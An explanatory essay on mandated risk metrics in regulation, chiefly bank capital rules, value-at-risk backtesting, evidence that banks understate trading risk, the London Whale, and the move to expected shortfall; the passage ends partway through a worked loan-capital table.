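# What happens when regulators fix the risk metric that safety must be measured by

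## How a risk measure becomes a legal requirement

A mandated risk metric is a quantity that a regulator requires firms to use when they show that a risk is acceptable. Much safety law works without one. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the United Kingdom, requires every firm to "maintain adequate financial resources" at all times (Fundamental Rule 4, *Fundamental Rules*, 2014). The rule contains no figure, so a bank and its supervisor have to work out what "adequate" means for that bank in that year. In contrast, the Basel Committee, the international body in which bank supervisors agree common standards, sets a figure that a bank must meet however prudent its managers are. The bank's total capital must be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Capital is, roughly, the money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and risk-weighted assets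 are the bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness.

Regulators use numerical risk measures in banking and, more hesitantly, in nuclear power. More recently, lawmakers have also tied duties for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to a number. Most of the difficulties start when what a firm may do depends on a number, because the firm then has a reason to care about the number as well as the risk.

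### The five parts of a mandated metric

A rule that fixes a risk metric has five parts: the quantity, the threshold, who calculates the result, what happens as a result, and how the rule can be changed. These overlap with the criteria that the legal scholar Coglianese (2017) uses in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* to classify performance-based rules, which set an outcome and leave the means to the firm. His criteria include how specific the outcome is, how close it is to the regulator's real goal, and who has to prove compliance.

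Regulators usually set requirements on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. They do this for banks because nobody can directly measure the chance that a bank will fail next year. The choice of proxy matters a good deal because two proxies can respond differently to the same change. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists both risk-based ratios and a minimum leverage ratio of 4% for banks under the Federal Reserve. Leverage requirements generally ignore how risky the assets are (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets with an average risk weight of 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are $50 million, so an 8% risk-based requirement is $4 million, the same as the 4% leverage requirement. If the average weight falls to 40%, the risk-based requirement drops to $3.2 million and the leverage requirement stays at $4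 million. (This example ignores differences in what the two ratios count as capital.) The average weight may have fallen because the bank now holds safer assets, or only because someone calculated it more generously.

In *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash (2003) distinguish thresholds that express a judgment about acceptable risk from those that reflect what known technology can achieve. They also distinguish measured quantities, such as smokestack emissions recorded by a continuous monitor, from predicted ones, such as the output of a computer simulation of a nuclear plant.

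Whoever runs a model has a lot of influence over the quantity it predicts. Since 1996 the Basel rules have still let banks calculate some of their capital charges with their own risk models, called internal models, if a supervisor approves. *Basel III C* (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014) explains that regulators worried a uniform formula would crowd out banks' own risk management. Internal models also typically produced lower charges than the standard formula, which gave banks a reason to build them.

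The consequence can range from a reporting duty to the refusal of a licence. Congress leaves US bank regulators wide discretion to set or change capital requirements, which they do by regulation, often following a Basel agreement. They can change how much capital banks need by moving the required ratio or by redefining what goes into it. Since 2025 the US agencies have issued proposed and final rules that would, on net, reduce required capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*.

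Applied to four fields, the five parts come out as follows.

| Field | Quantity | Threshold | Who calculates | What follows | How the rule changes | Role of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Capital relative to risk-weighted assets | At least 8% (total capital) | The bank, with standard weights or an approved model | A bank below the line must raise capital or cut risk | National regulators amend their regulations, often after a Basel agreement | **Mandated** |
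| Nuclear plants (US) | Calculated accident risk, such as core damage frequency | Health objectives from 1986 and values that stand in for them | The plant's owner or applicant | The result informs the licensing decision | The regulator revises its policy or guidance | **Guidance** |
| Automated vehicles | No single quantity | No common value | The developer assembles the evidence | An assessor accepts or rejects the case for a stated use | The developer updates the case as the system changes | **Argument**, where regulators ask for a safety case |
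| AI: training compute (EU) | Arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP) | 10^25 | The developer | Extra duties for the developer | The European Commission can amend the threshold | **Mandated**, as a trigger for duties |
| AI: dangerous capabilities | Results of capability tests | A described level of ability | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Stronger safeguards | The developer revises its own framework | **Argument**, with test results as evidence |

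Only the bank row is a fully mandated metric. Core damage frequency, the calculated yearly frequency of accidents that severely damage a reactor's fuel, has had a weaker role. In *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, written for a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, White (2024) describes how such numbers informed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) decisions for decades without being a formal requirement. The NRC's legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", and in White's view a good risk number can contribute to that finding but cannot establish it alone. In the automated-vehicle row, the developer offers a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which may include many numbers. The 10^25 FLOP rule does fix a number in law, but the number only determines which developers have extra duties, so staying below it does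 not show whether a model is safe.

### Why regulators want a number

White's history of reactor licensing is a fair illustration of the argument from predictability. Early US regulators licensed "by order": staff judged each application on its own against general, qualitative requirements. The method was flexible and easy to set up, but it made every review laborious, and the criteria could shift from one applicant to the next. White cites the Congressional Budget Office, which named changing requirements in the 1970s as a major source of delay. Some of these changes forced redesigns of reactors already under construction. Licensing "by rule" gives applicants a clearer idea of what they have to show, though it is less flexible towards designs that meet a rule's purpose but not its wording. However, the rules that replaced case-by-case judgment mostly prescribed equipment and methods, so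 the history supports fixed rules in general more than it supports numerical risk limits.

Numerical rules are also easier to enforce and leave less to the official's judgment. Coglianese and Nash compare two rules for plants beside a railway line. A loose rule requires the railway to keep vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or obstructing visibility, while a tight one requires it to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. The loose rule gives both the railway and the inspector more discretion, and they can disagree in good faith about a particular bush, whereas they can check compliance with the tight rule by measuring the distance. The economist Kip Viscusi, whom Coglianese and Nash cite, thinks regulators should state performance standards in quantitative terms whenever they can.

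A fixed metric also makes banks easier to compare. A supervisor can rank hundreds of banks by capital ratio, but could hardly do so from hundreds of written assessments of capital adequacy. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, makes the more general point that once a system is too large for a manager to hold in their head, somebody has to turn it into measurements that trigger further investigation. But a ranking is reliable only if the banks calculate their ratios consistently, and with internal models the consistency can be poor. McNamara and colleagues describe a Basel Committee exercise, published in 2013, in which 17 banks ran their models on the same hypothetical trading portfolios. For one of the two most diversified portfolios, the resulting capital requirements ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, a threefold gap that came from the modelling, since the assets were identical.

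Coglianese describes several drawbacks of performance standards in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). Firms can evade them, as Volkswagen did with US limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. A firm can also legally meet the test in whatever way suits it best, with less benefit to the public than the regulator intended. And a regulator that focuses on one goal may damage another. When US regulators required medicine containers that children could not open, adults struggled with them too, and many left the bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. Similarly, the original air bag test used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it created additional risk for children and smaller adults.

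The Regulatory Review essay *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) argues that performance-based regulation works only as well as the regulator can monitor outcomes. This is a serious problem for rare disasters, because there are few outcomes to monitor and the regulator has to rely on predictions. Regulators may respond by prescribing the predictive model in detail. Coglianese and Nash warn that this can bring back many of the drawbacks of prescriptive rules, and the firm loses the freedom that made a performance standard attractive.

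It is hard to say how often these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Coglianese finds little empirical research on the strengths or weaknesses of performance-based rules. The cases above show that the drawbacks are real but give little indication of how common they are.

### Gaming, model risk and ossification

Three kinds of failure recur with mandated metrics, and people often confuse them. Gaming means improving the reported number without reducing the risk it represents by a matching amount. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Metric ossification occurs when a metric stays in rules and practice after the conditions that justified it have changed.

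Suppose a maritime regulator licenses a ferry only if its calculated chance of capsizing is below 10 in 100,000 per year, and prescribes a formula for calculating that chance from wave heights, loading and hull shape.

- One operator submits wave records from the calmest route it has ever sailed. The number falls, and the ferry is exactly as likely to capsize as before. This is gaming. An inspector could catch it by comparing the submission with the full records.
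- Suppose instead that every operator submits honest data, but the formula assumes that vehicles on the car deck never slide. In heavy seas they do. This is model risk, and an audit of the inputs would find nothing wrong. The regulator would have to test the formula itself, against accidents or experiments.
- Now suppose that the formula was sound for the steel ferries of its day. Thirty years later most operators run light catamarans, and the engineers on both sides know that the formula fits them badly. It stays in force because the licences, software and insurance contracts all refer to it. This is ossification. The technical knowledge exists, and what is missing is a procedure (or the will) to act on it.

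The categories overlap. An old formula is also wrong for the new ferries, and the longer it stays in force, the more time operators have to learn which inputs change its result. The categories are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Accounting for sliding cars requires a better formula, but operators could still choose their wave records unless audits were also stricter.

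### Goodhart's and Campbell's observations

Discussions of regulatory metrics usually cite Goodhart's law, often in words that the British economist Charles Goodhart did not write. His encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes how the law originated. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. That year, Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

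The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a broader 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Davies objects that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, which remains a good measure. He takes Goodhart's point to be about proxies for a complex system's internal state, which nobody can observe directly. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the regularities Goodhart described are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Even on this narrower reading, the law covers most of the metrics in the table. A reactor's core damage frequency and a bank's value-at-risk (the loss that its trading portfolio should exceed only rarely) are both estimates of something unobservable.

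The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion in the 1970s from his work on evaluating social programmes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his statement that the more weight social decisions place on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was supposed to track. Campbell went beyond Goodhart in claiming that the activity suffers as well as the statistic. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to specific test items, so the scores stopped measuring achievement and the teaching got worse. Campbell took such evidence seriously but acknowledged that it was mostly anecdotal.

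Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a proxy that was imperfect all along from one that gets worse because people act on it, which neither observation does. In their simplest case, the metric M equals the true goal G plus random error. Selecting for a good M then also selects for favorable errors, even if the errors average zero and nobody cheats.

The ferries show how large the effect can be. Suppose that true capsizing risk across the fleet averages 14 in 100,000 with a standard deviation of 3, that the formula's error also has a standard deviation of 3, and that both are normally distributed. One ferry has a calculated risk of 8, which is within the limit of 10. The best estimate of its true risk gives the calculation a weight of 3²/(3² + 3²), or one half, so the estimate is halfway between 14 and 8, at 11, which is above the limit. If the regulator could cut the error to a standard deviation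 of 1, the weight would rise to nine tenths and the estimate would be 8.6. Better measurement reduces this problem, though Manheim and Garrabrant stress that it remains to some degree with any inexact metric. Selection can also push firms into extreme conditions where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds, again without any intent to deceive.

In their other two categories, the link between metric and goal changes because of the regulator's own intervention or the actions of an agent with different aims, such as the operator with the calm-weather records. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, therefore treats finding a metric closer to the true goal as a separate problem from preventing its distortion. Regulators can contribute to the distortion. Goodhart remarks that authorities who have set a target like to show that firms are meeting it, and may be lenient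 about manipulation they can see.

A proxy can get worse even when everyone complies honestly. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Daníelsson (2001) argues that forecasts can change financial risk, whereas they don't change the weather. If many banks use similar risk models under similar limits, a shock pushes them all to sell the same assets at once. Prices then fall further, and data from calm years become a poor guide. Daníelsson believes something like this happened in the Russian crisis of 1998, and concludes that a risk model "breaks down when used for regulatory purposes". This claim is much stronger than Goodhart's "will tend to", and one crisis is weak evidence for a universal rule. The mechanism is still plausible, and auditing each bank's inputs or testing each model on past data would not reveal it.

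## Bank trading risk: how value-at-risk sets capital and why banks understate it

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a given small probability over a given period. A bank whose one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks calculate VaR for their trading books, which hold the bonds, shares, currencies, commodities and derivatives they buy and sell. Since the late 1990s, many large banks have had to hold capital in proportion to the VaR their own models produce. Gaming is easier to check for here than with most mandated metrics, because the bank's VaR for each day can be compared with its actual profit or loss a day later.

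### The 1996 rule, step by step

The Basel Committee first proposed a standard formula for trading risk, in April 1993. Banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee accepted this in a revised proposal of April 1995 and settled the details in January 1996, as the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) recounts. The amendment itself, which the BIS published (the Bank for International Settlements, where the Committee has its secretariat), sets out the calculation for a bank with an approved model:

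1. Every day, the bank estimates the loss that its trading book should exceed with a probability of only 1% over ten trading days. It may estimate a one-day VaR and multiply by the square root of ten, about 3.16.
2. It averages these figures over the past 60 business days.
3. It multiplies the average by at least 3. The supervisor can set a higher factor if the bank manages its risks poorly.
4. It adds between 0 and 1 to that factor, depending on how often its recent losses exceeded VaR.
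5. It compares the result with the previous day's VaR and holds capital equal to the higher of the two.

Writing k for the add-on in step 4, the formula is:

capital charge = max [ VaR yesterday, (3 + k) × average VaR over the past 60 business days ]

A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million has a ten-day VaR of about $31.6 million and, with no add-on, a capital charge of about $95 million. Yesterday's VaR determines the charge only if it is more than three times the recent average. To combine trading risk with the risk of its loans, the bank multiplies the charge by 12.5 (the inverse of the 8% minimum capital ratio) and adds the result, here about $1.2 billion, to its risk-weighted assets.

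The Committee required at least one year of price data but let each bank choose its type of model. A bank could replay past price changes, generate random scenarios or work from a table of volatilities and correlations.

The factor of 3 drew the most criticism. Some banks argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor, and others argued that a high one would discourage banks from using models. The Committee answered that extreme price moves happen more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that VaR misses risks taken and closed within a day. These are good reasons for a factor above 1, but the Committee did not derive 3 from them. It made a judgment about prudence, calling 3 "appropriate and reasonable".

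The add-on depends on backtesting, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) requires banks to compare one-day VaR with the next day's trading result, because a portfolio changes too much over ten days for a fair test. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. Each quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions over that period.

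The first five columns of the table below show the Committee's schedule and its calculation of how often an accurate model would do this badly by chance. The last two columns show a separate calculation, explained after the table, for a bank whose true VaR is 100.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Add-on | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many | Reported VaR that leads to this count | Charge |
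|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 0 | 3.00 | – | 100 (2.5 expected) | 300 |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 3.40 | 10.8% | 88 | 300 |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 3.50 | 4.1% | 85 | 298 |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 3.65 | 1.4% | 82 | 300 |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.4% | 80 | 299 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 77 | 298 |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 4.00 | Under 0.1% | 75 or less | 301 or less |

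In the yellow zone, the supervisor should normally apply the add-on unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the add-on is meant to be automatic, with a rare exemption for a sudden, lasting change in market conditions.

The Committee chose three zones because no single cutoff works well. With a cutoff of five exceptions, the test flags 10.8% of accurate models and passes 12.8% of models whose VaR covers only 97% of days. Raising the cutoff to seven reduces the false alarms to 1.4% but passes 37.5% of the weaker models. If returns are normally distributed, a 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and a 97% VaR is 1.88, so the weaker models report about a fifth less risk.

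### What a bank gains by understating VaR

Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is a constant 100 and its daily returns are independent and normally distributed. If the bank reports 100, it can expect to stay in the green zone and hold 300 in capital.

If the bank reports a VaR of 80, that figure is 1.86 standard deviations instead of 2.33. Losses exceed it on 3.1% of days, or about 7.8 days in 250. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, so the capital requirement is 3.75 × 80 = 300, the same as before.

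If the bank reports a VaR of 60, losses exceed that figure on 8.1% of days, or about 20 exceptions a year. But the multiplier is capped at 4, so the bank holds 4 × 60 = 240 in capital, a fifth less than if it had reported honestly.

The last column of the table shows that the charge stays close to 300 throughout the yellow zone. This follows from how the Committee chose the add-ons. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a model covers 98% of days. For normal returns, a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times a 98% VaR, and raising a multiplier of 3 by 14% takes an add-on of about 0.40. The yellow-zone add-ons therefore roughly restore the missing capital and add almost no penalty. Once a bank's reported VaR falls below 75, the add-on no longer fully restores the missing capital, and every further cut in reported VaR lowers the charge.

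The bank also benefits from the delay before its multiplier rises. When it starts reporting 80, its multiplier is still 3, so it holds 240 once the 60-day average has caught up. It should then have about two exceptions a quarter and will typically need three quarters to reach the yellow zone. Even in the long run, its average charge is slightly lower than an honest bank's, because an honest bank sometimes has enough exceptions by chance to raise its own multiplier. Weighted by the probability of each exception count, the average charge is about 305 for the honest bank and a little over 293 for the one that reports 80.

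The calculation ignores that real returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, that exceptions cluster because volatile days follow one another, and that true VaR changes daily. Most importantly, it leaves out the only deterrent to a large understatement in this example, which is the risk of losing the model. A supervisor who sees 20 exceptions can investigate the model and, in the most serious cases, withdraw approval, which forces the bank back to the costlier standard formula.

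It is hard to say how credible that threat was. A contribution to a 1996 *Panel Discussion* of the new rules criticized the consequences of failing the backtest as vague and very much at the supervisor's discretion. It also objected that the framework treats 250 trading days as 250 independent experiments.

### Evidence that banks short of capital understate

Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), two vice presidents at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had expected the new capital charges to match banks' true exposures more closely and to let supervisors compare risk across institutions. US banks subject to the rule had to comply by January 1, 1998, according to *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

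The best-known test of how banks behaved came two decades later, in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017). The paper uses VaR figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Its main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter between 2002 and 2013. It tests whether a bank has more exceptions after its equity capital has fallen, because that is when new capital is most expensive and a lower capital charge helps the bank most.

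A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in a hundred. A rise in these exceptions therefore points to a fault in the reported VaR, whatever the bank's appetite for risk. Begley and colleagues also compared each bank with its own average and removed effects shared by all banks in a given quarter, so neither a permanently weak model nor a shock that hit every bank equally can explain the result.

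They found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity ratio led to 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. The average trading-risk charge at their banks in 2008 was $1.67 billion, so a 20% reduction would cut a typical bank's charge by about $330 million. The relationship was strongest when the whole system was in trouble. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

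Another possible explanation is that banks that prepared badly for the 2007–2009 crisis both lost capital and had poor models, without anyone deliberately understating risk. To test for deliberate understatement, Begley and colleagues used the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone, so it has a good reason to avoid more. A bank with four can expect to end up in the yellow zone and face extra scrutiny anyway, so it loses less by understating its risk. Model quality should not change abruptly between three exceptions and four, yet banks with two or three recent exceptions averaged 0.50 in the next quarter, while those with four to seven averaged 2.48.

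This second test is suggestive but weaker than the first. Only 24 observations fall in the yellow group. Exceptions also cluster in turbulent periods, so a bank that has just had several is likely to have more, even if it reports honestly. The evidence that low equity matters more above the line than below it is borderline in the full sample (p = 0.06), although the estimate is larger among banks close to the line. The link between low capital and later exceptions looks solid, and deliberate understatement is the most likely reason for a good part of it, although these data don't show intent directly.

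Banks can understate VaR through modelling choices that the rules leave open. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined three of these choices in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*. By their most conservative estimates, reported VaR was about 10% higher when banks used random-scenario simulation, about 13% higher when they scaled up a one-day VaR, and 50% higher when they used more than the minimum year of data. Banks with little equity were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative choice. Outside volatile periods, the looser choices did not lead to frequent exceptions, so the backtest would rarely have penalized them. All of these choices are legal and technically defensible, so it is very hard for a supervisor to prove that a bank is gaming the rules.

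*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) tracks model changes at 17 banks from 2002 to 2019, using 920 quarterly observations. Of the 252 revisions, 146 lowered required capital. For the banks that disclosed amounts, which they began to do in late 2013, revisions that loosened a model saved more than $125 million a quarter on average, while those that tightened one cost just over $50 million. Sizova puts the average cost of the backtesting add-on at $11 million or more a quarter. That average includes many quarters with no add-on, and a revision that lowers capital may be a real improvement, so the comparison overstates the incentive to loosen models. It still suggests that the add-on is a small consideration for most banks.

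She also studied a US rule that took effect in 2013 and was meant to make banks capture trading risk more fully. Afterwards, relative to banks elsewhere, US banks had about 50% more exceptions than before and reported about 35% less risk. US banks were cutting back trading on their own account in those years because of the Volcker Rule, so some of the fall in VaR may reflect a real fall in risk. But a smaller trading book doesn't explain why losses exceeded VaR more often.

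Her evidence on whether exceptions push banks to fix their models is much less reliable, and it cannot support a conclusion either way because the result changes sign between versions of the paper. In the 2022 version, one more exception in the past year makes a bank 10 percentage points less likely to revise its model. In the 2021 version, Sizova (2021) reported that it makes a bank 6 percentage points more likely to do so, using 19 banks, a shorter period and a different statistical method for isolating cause and effect.

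### Why early studies found that banks overstated VaR

The first studies, surveyed in Ewerhart's *Banks, Internal Models, and the Problem of Adverse Selection* (2002), suggested that banks overstated VaR. A Basel Committee review of more than 40 banks in the second half of 1998 found that almost half had no exceptions, although fewer than 29% of accurate models should have none over six months. Another study, by Berkowitz and O'Brien, covered six of the largest US dealers from January 1998 to March 2000. At four of them, reported VaR was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the level that losses actually exceeded on 1% of days. Only one of the six had more than three exceptions in 500 days, when the expected number was five.

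Overstating VaR is puzzling because it ties up capital unnecessarily. Berkowitz and O'Brien offered technical reasons. Banks left steady fee income out of their VaR but included it in the daily results, which made losses look smaller. Many also added up the VaRs of separate units as if they could all have their worst day at once. Ewerhart accepts that this made the models inaccurate but asks why banks didn't scale the figures down if capital was scarce.

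His own explanation is adverse selection, which arises when one side of a relationship knows something important that the other cannot verify. The supervisor wants every bank's chance of failure to be low but cannot tell prudent banks from reckless ones, and a prudent bank cannot credibly prove that it is prudent. In Ewerhart's model, the prudent bank therefore invests and reports more cautiously than is best for it or for society, and is worse off because of the reckless banks.

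The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Begley and colleagues also found very few exceptions in calm years, 0.09 a quarter between 2002 and 2006 against an expected 0.63. The figure rose to 1.52 in 2007–2009 and fell to 0.15 in 2010–2013. They suggest that banks in the green zone overstate VaR a little to avoid scrutiny, which is a simpler explanation than Ewerhart's. Part of the pattern must also be mechanical, because a model that relies on past prices overstates risk after a turbulent period and understates it as the next one begins. The average over all years is not very informative for a regulator, since capital matters most in the years when VaR was too low.

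### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, held the positions. They were so large that other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, the trader who managed them in London, "the London Whale."

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and a task force of the bank's own managers each reported on the affair in 2013. In January 2012, the office exceeded its VaR limit. Before the end of the month, the bank gave it a new VaR model that cut its reported VaR by about half. This ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to their positions. In May, after losses had mounted, the bank went back to the old model and published a first-quarter VaR for the office that was nearly twice the figure it had announced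 a month earlier.

The task force found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, this halved the measured changes and made the market look less volatile than it was. The 1996 backtesting framework includes a similar error, a computer dividing by the wrong number, as an example of the most serious kind of model fault.

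The wrong formula seems to have been an honest mistake, so the case is partly one of model error. But staff had pressed for quick approval of the new model because it would end the breach, and people who want a lower number are unlikely to look hard for the reason it is low. The limit was internal and separate from the capital rule, so the bank's own managers were also relying on the figure, and it misled them as well as outsiders.

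### Losses beyond the cutoff

Even an accurate and honestly reported VaR gives only the loss that a bank should exceed on 1% of days, not how much the bank loses on those days.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of the 10 worst days | 110 | 1,000 |
| Loss on each of the next 15 days | 100 | 100 |
| Result on the other 975 days | Loss under 100, or a gain | Loss under 100, or a gain |
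| 99% VaR | 100 | 100 |
| Expected exceptions in 250 days | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 104 | 460 |

Both portfolios exceed a loss of 100 on exactly 1% of days, so they have the same VaR, the same capital charge and the same backtesting record. But portfolio B can lose nine times as much on a bad day. A trader can build a similar portfolio by selling insurance against rare events, which earns a small premium almost every day and occasionally loses a very large amount. If the chance of that loss is below 1%, it may not affect VaR at all. Traders can therefore game VaR in a way that no backtest of exceptions can detect, because the number of exceptions is correct.

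Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days, or 25 days in 1,000. For portfolio A this is (10 × 110 + 15 × 100) / 25 = 104, and for portfolio B it is (10 × 1,000 + 15 × 100) / 25 = 460. For normally distributed returns, a 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 of a 99% VaR. Replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall therefore changes measured risk little for portfolios with close to normal returns, but a great deal for those exposed to rare, very large losses.

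Expected shortfall, however, is estimated from very few observations. The worst 2.5% of trading days in a year is only about six days. Mariathasan and colleagues point out that expected shortfall is more sensitive than VaR to how much history a bank uses. Banks with little capital already seem to exploit this choice, among others.

### From VaR to expected shortfall, 2009–2026

The financial crisis led the Basel Committee to conclude in July 2009 that the 1996 rule did "not capture some key risks" and that this had contributed to losses and to the build-up of debt in trading books. The Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* added a separate charge for the risk that a borrower defaults or that its credit rating changes. It also added a second VaR, stressed VaR, which a bank calculates as if markets were going through a period of severe losses. US regulators adopted both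 VaR-based charges in a final rule published in August 2012 (Federal Register, 2012), which applied from January 2013. Stressed VaR reduces the problem of relying on data from calm markets, but like any VaR, it ignores the size of the losses beyond its cutoff.

The Basel Committee adopted expected shortfall in January 2016 and revised the new standard in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). Banks calculate the shortfall at the 97.5% level for a period of market stress. The standard no longer assumes that a bank could get out of any position within ten days. The horizon now varies with how easily the bank could sell the position, according to the summary in FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*.

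Under the new standard, banks still use VaR to test their models, because counting exceptions is much easier than checking an average of rare losses. The multiplier now starts at 1.5 instead of 3, and backtesting can add up to 0.5, half the previous maximum. Because both were halved, the largest possible penalty still raises the charge by one third. In that respect, the incentive to report honestly is about as weak as it was in 1996, though Sizova warns that halving the add-on will weaken it.

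The larger change is that each trading desk must now qualify separately to use the model. A desk loses that right if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR, within twelve months. It must also show that the profits and losses its risk model produces are close to those from the bank's full pricing systems. This second test is for risk models that leave out something the traders' pricing includes.

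Desk-level tests make the threat of losing a model more believable, because the supervisor can disqualify one bad desk without disqualifying the whole bank. But a desk can still understate its risk considerably and usually pass. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example, a desk would expect 12 exceptions a year only if it reported about 72 instead of 100. A desk that reported 60 would expect about 20 exceptions and would almost certainly lose its model, while one that reported 80 would usually keep it.

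Adoption of the revised standard has been slow. The Committee first set a deadline of January 2022, then moved it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The European Union has twice postponed the new capital charges, most recently to January 2027, to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage while the United States had no final rule. The United Kingdom also chose January 2027 for most of its package but gave banks until January 2028 for the part on internal models. In the United States, a 2023 proposal that would have introduced expected shortfall never became final, and the agencies took up the subject again in a wider capital proposal in 2026.

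In all three places, banks with approved models therefore still calculate their binding trading-risk charge from VaR and stressed VaR in December 2026, almost eleven years after the Committee decided to replace VaR as the basis. The technical case against VaR was settled early, and most of the delay has come from disagreements over how much capital banks should hold and whether their foreign competitors would face the same rules.

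## Bank lending risk: what happened when banks estimated their own borrowers' default rates

Loans make up most of a typical bank's assets, so much of its capital requirement depends on how risky its borrowers look. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, gave every loan to a company in good standing a risk weight of 100%. A bank held the same capital for a loan to a stable utility as for one to a struggling airline, even though the airline paid more interest. Basel II, agreed in 2004, introduced the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Banks with their supervisor's approval could now replace the fixed weights with weights based on their own estimates of each borrower's risk.

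The bank supplies estimates, which the regulator's formula converts into a capital requirement. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the probability of default (PD), the share of borrowers with a given rating that will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and the loss given default (LGD), the share of that debt the bank would fail to recover.

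### The formula and a worked loan

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the calculation for a loan to a large company:

K = [ LGD × N( G(PD) / √(1 − R) + √(R / (1 − R)) × G(0.999) ) − PD × LGD ] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

- K is the capital requirement as a share of the loan.
- PD and LGD are the bank's estimates, as decimals.
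- EAD (exposure at default) is the amount the borrower would owe on default.
- M is the loan's maturity in years.
- N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and G is its inverse, so G(0.01) = −2.33.
- R is the correlation between borrowers' fortunes. It equals 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)).
- b controls the effect of maturity and equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².
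- 12.5 converts capital into risk-weighted assets, as it does for trading risk.

The formula is a value-at-risk for loans over one year at the 99.9% level. It assumes that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts, and that all companies' assets depend partly on one common factor, the state of the economy. G(PD) converts the bank's estimate into a default threshold. The term with G(0.999) shifts that threshold to its level in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, and N converts the result back into a default rate for that year. Multiplying by LGD gives the loss. The formula then subtracts the average loss, PD × LGD, because banks should cover it from interest and provisions. The last factor adds capital for longer loans, which have more time to deteriorate.

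For a loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the steps are:

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year | 6.31% | 4.40% |
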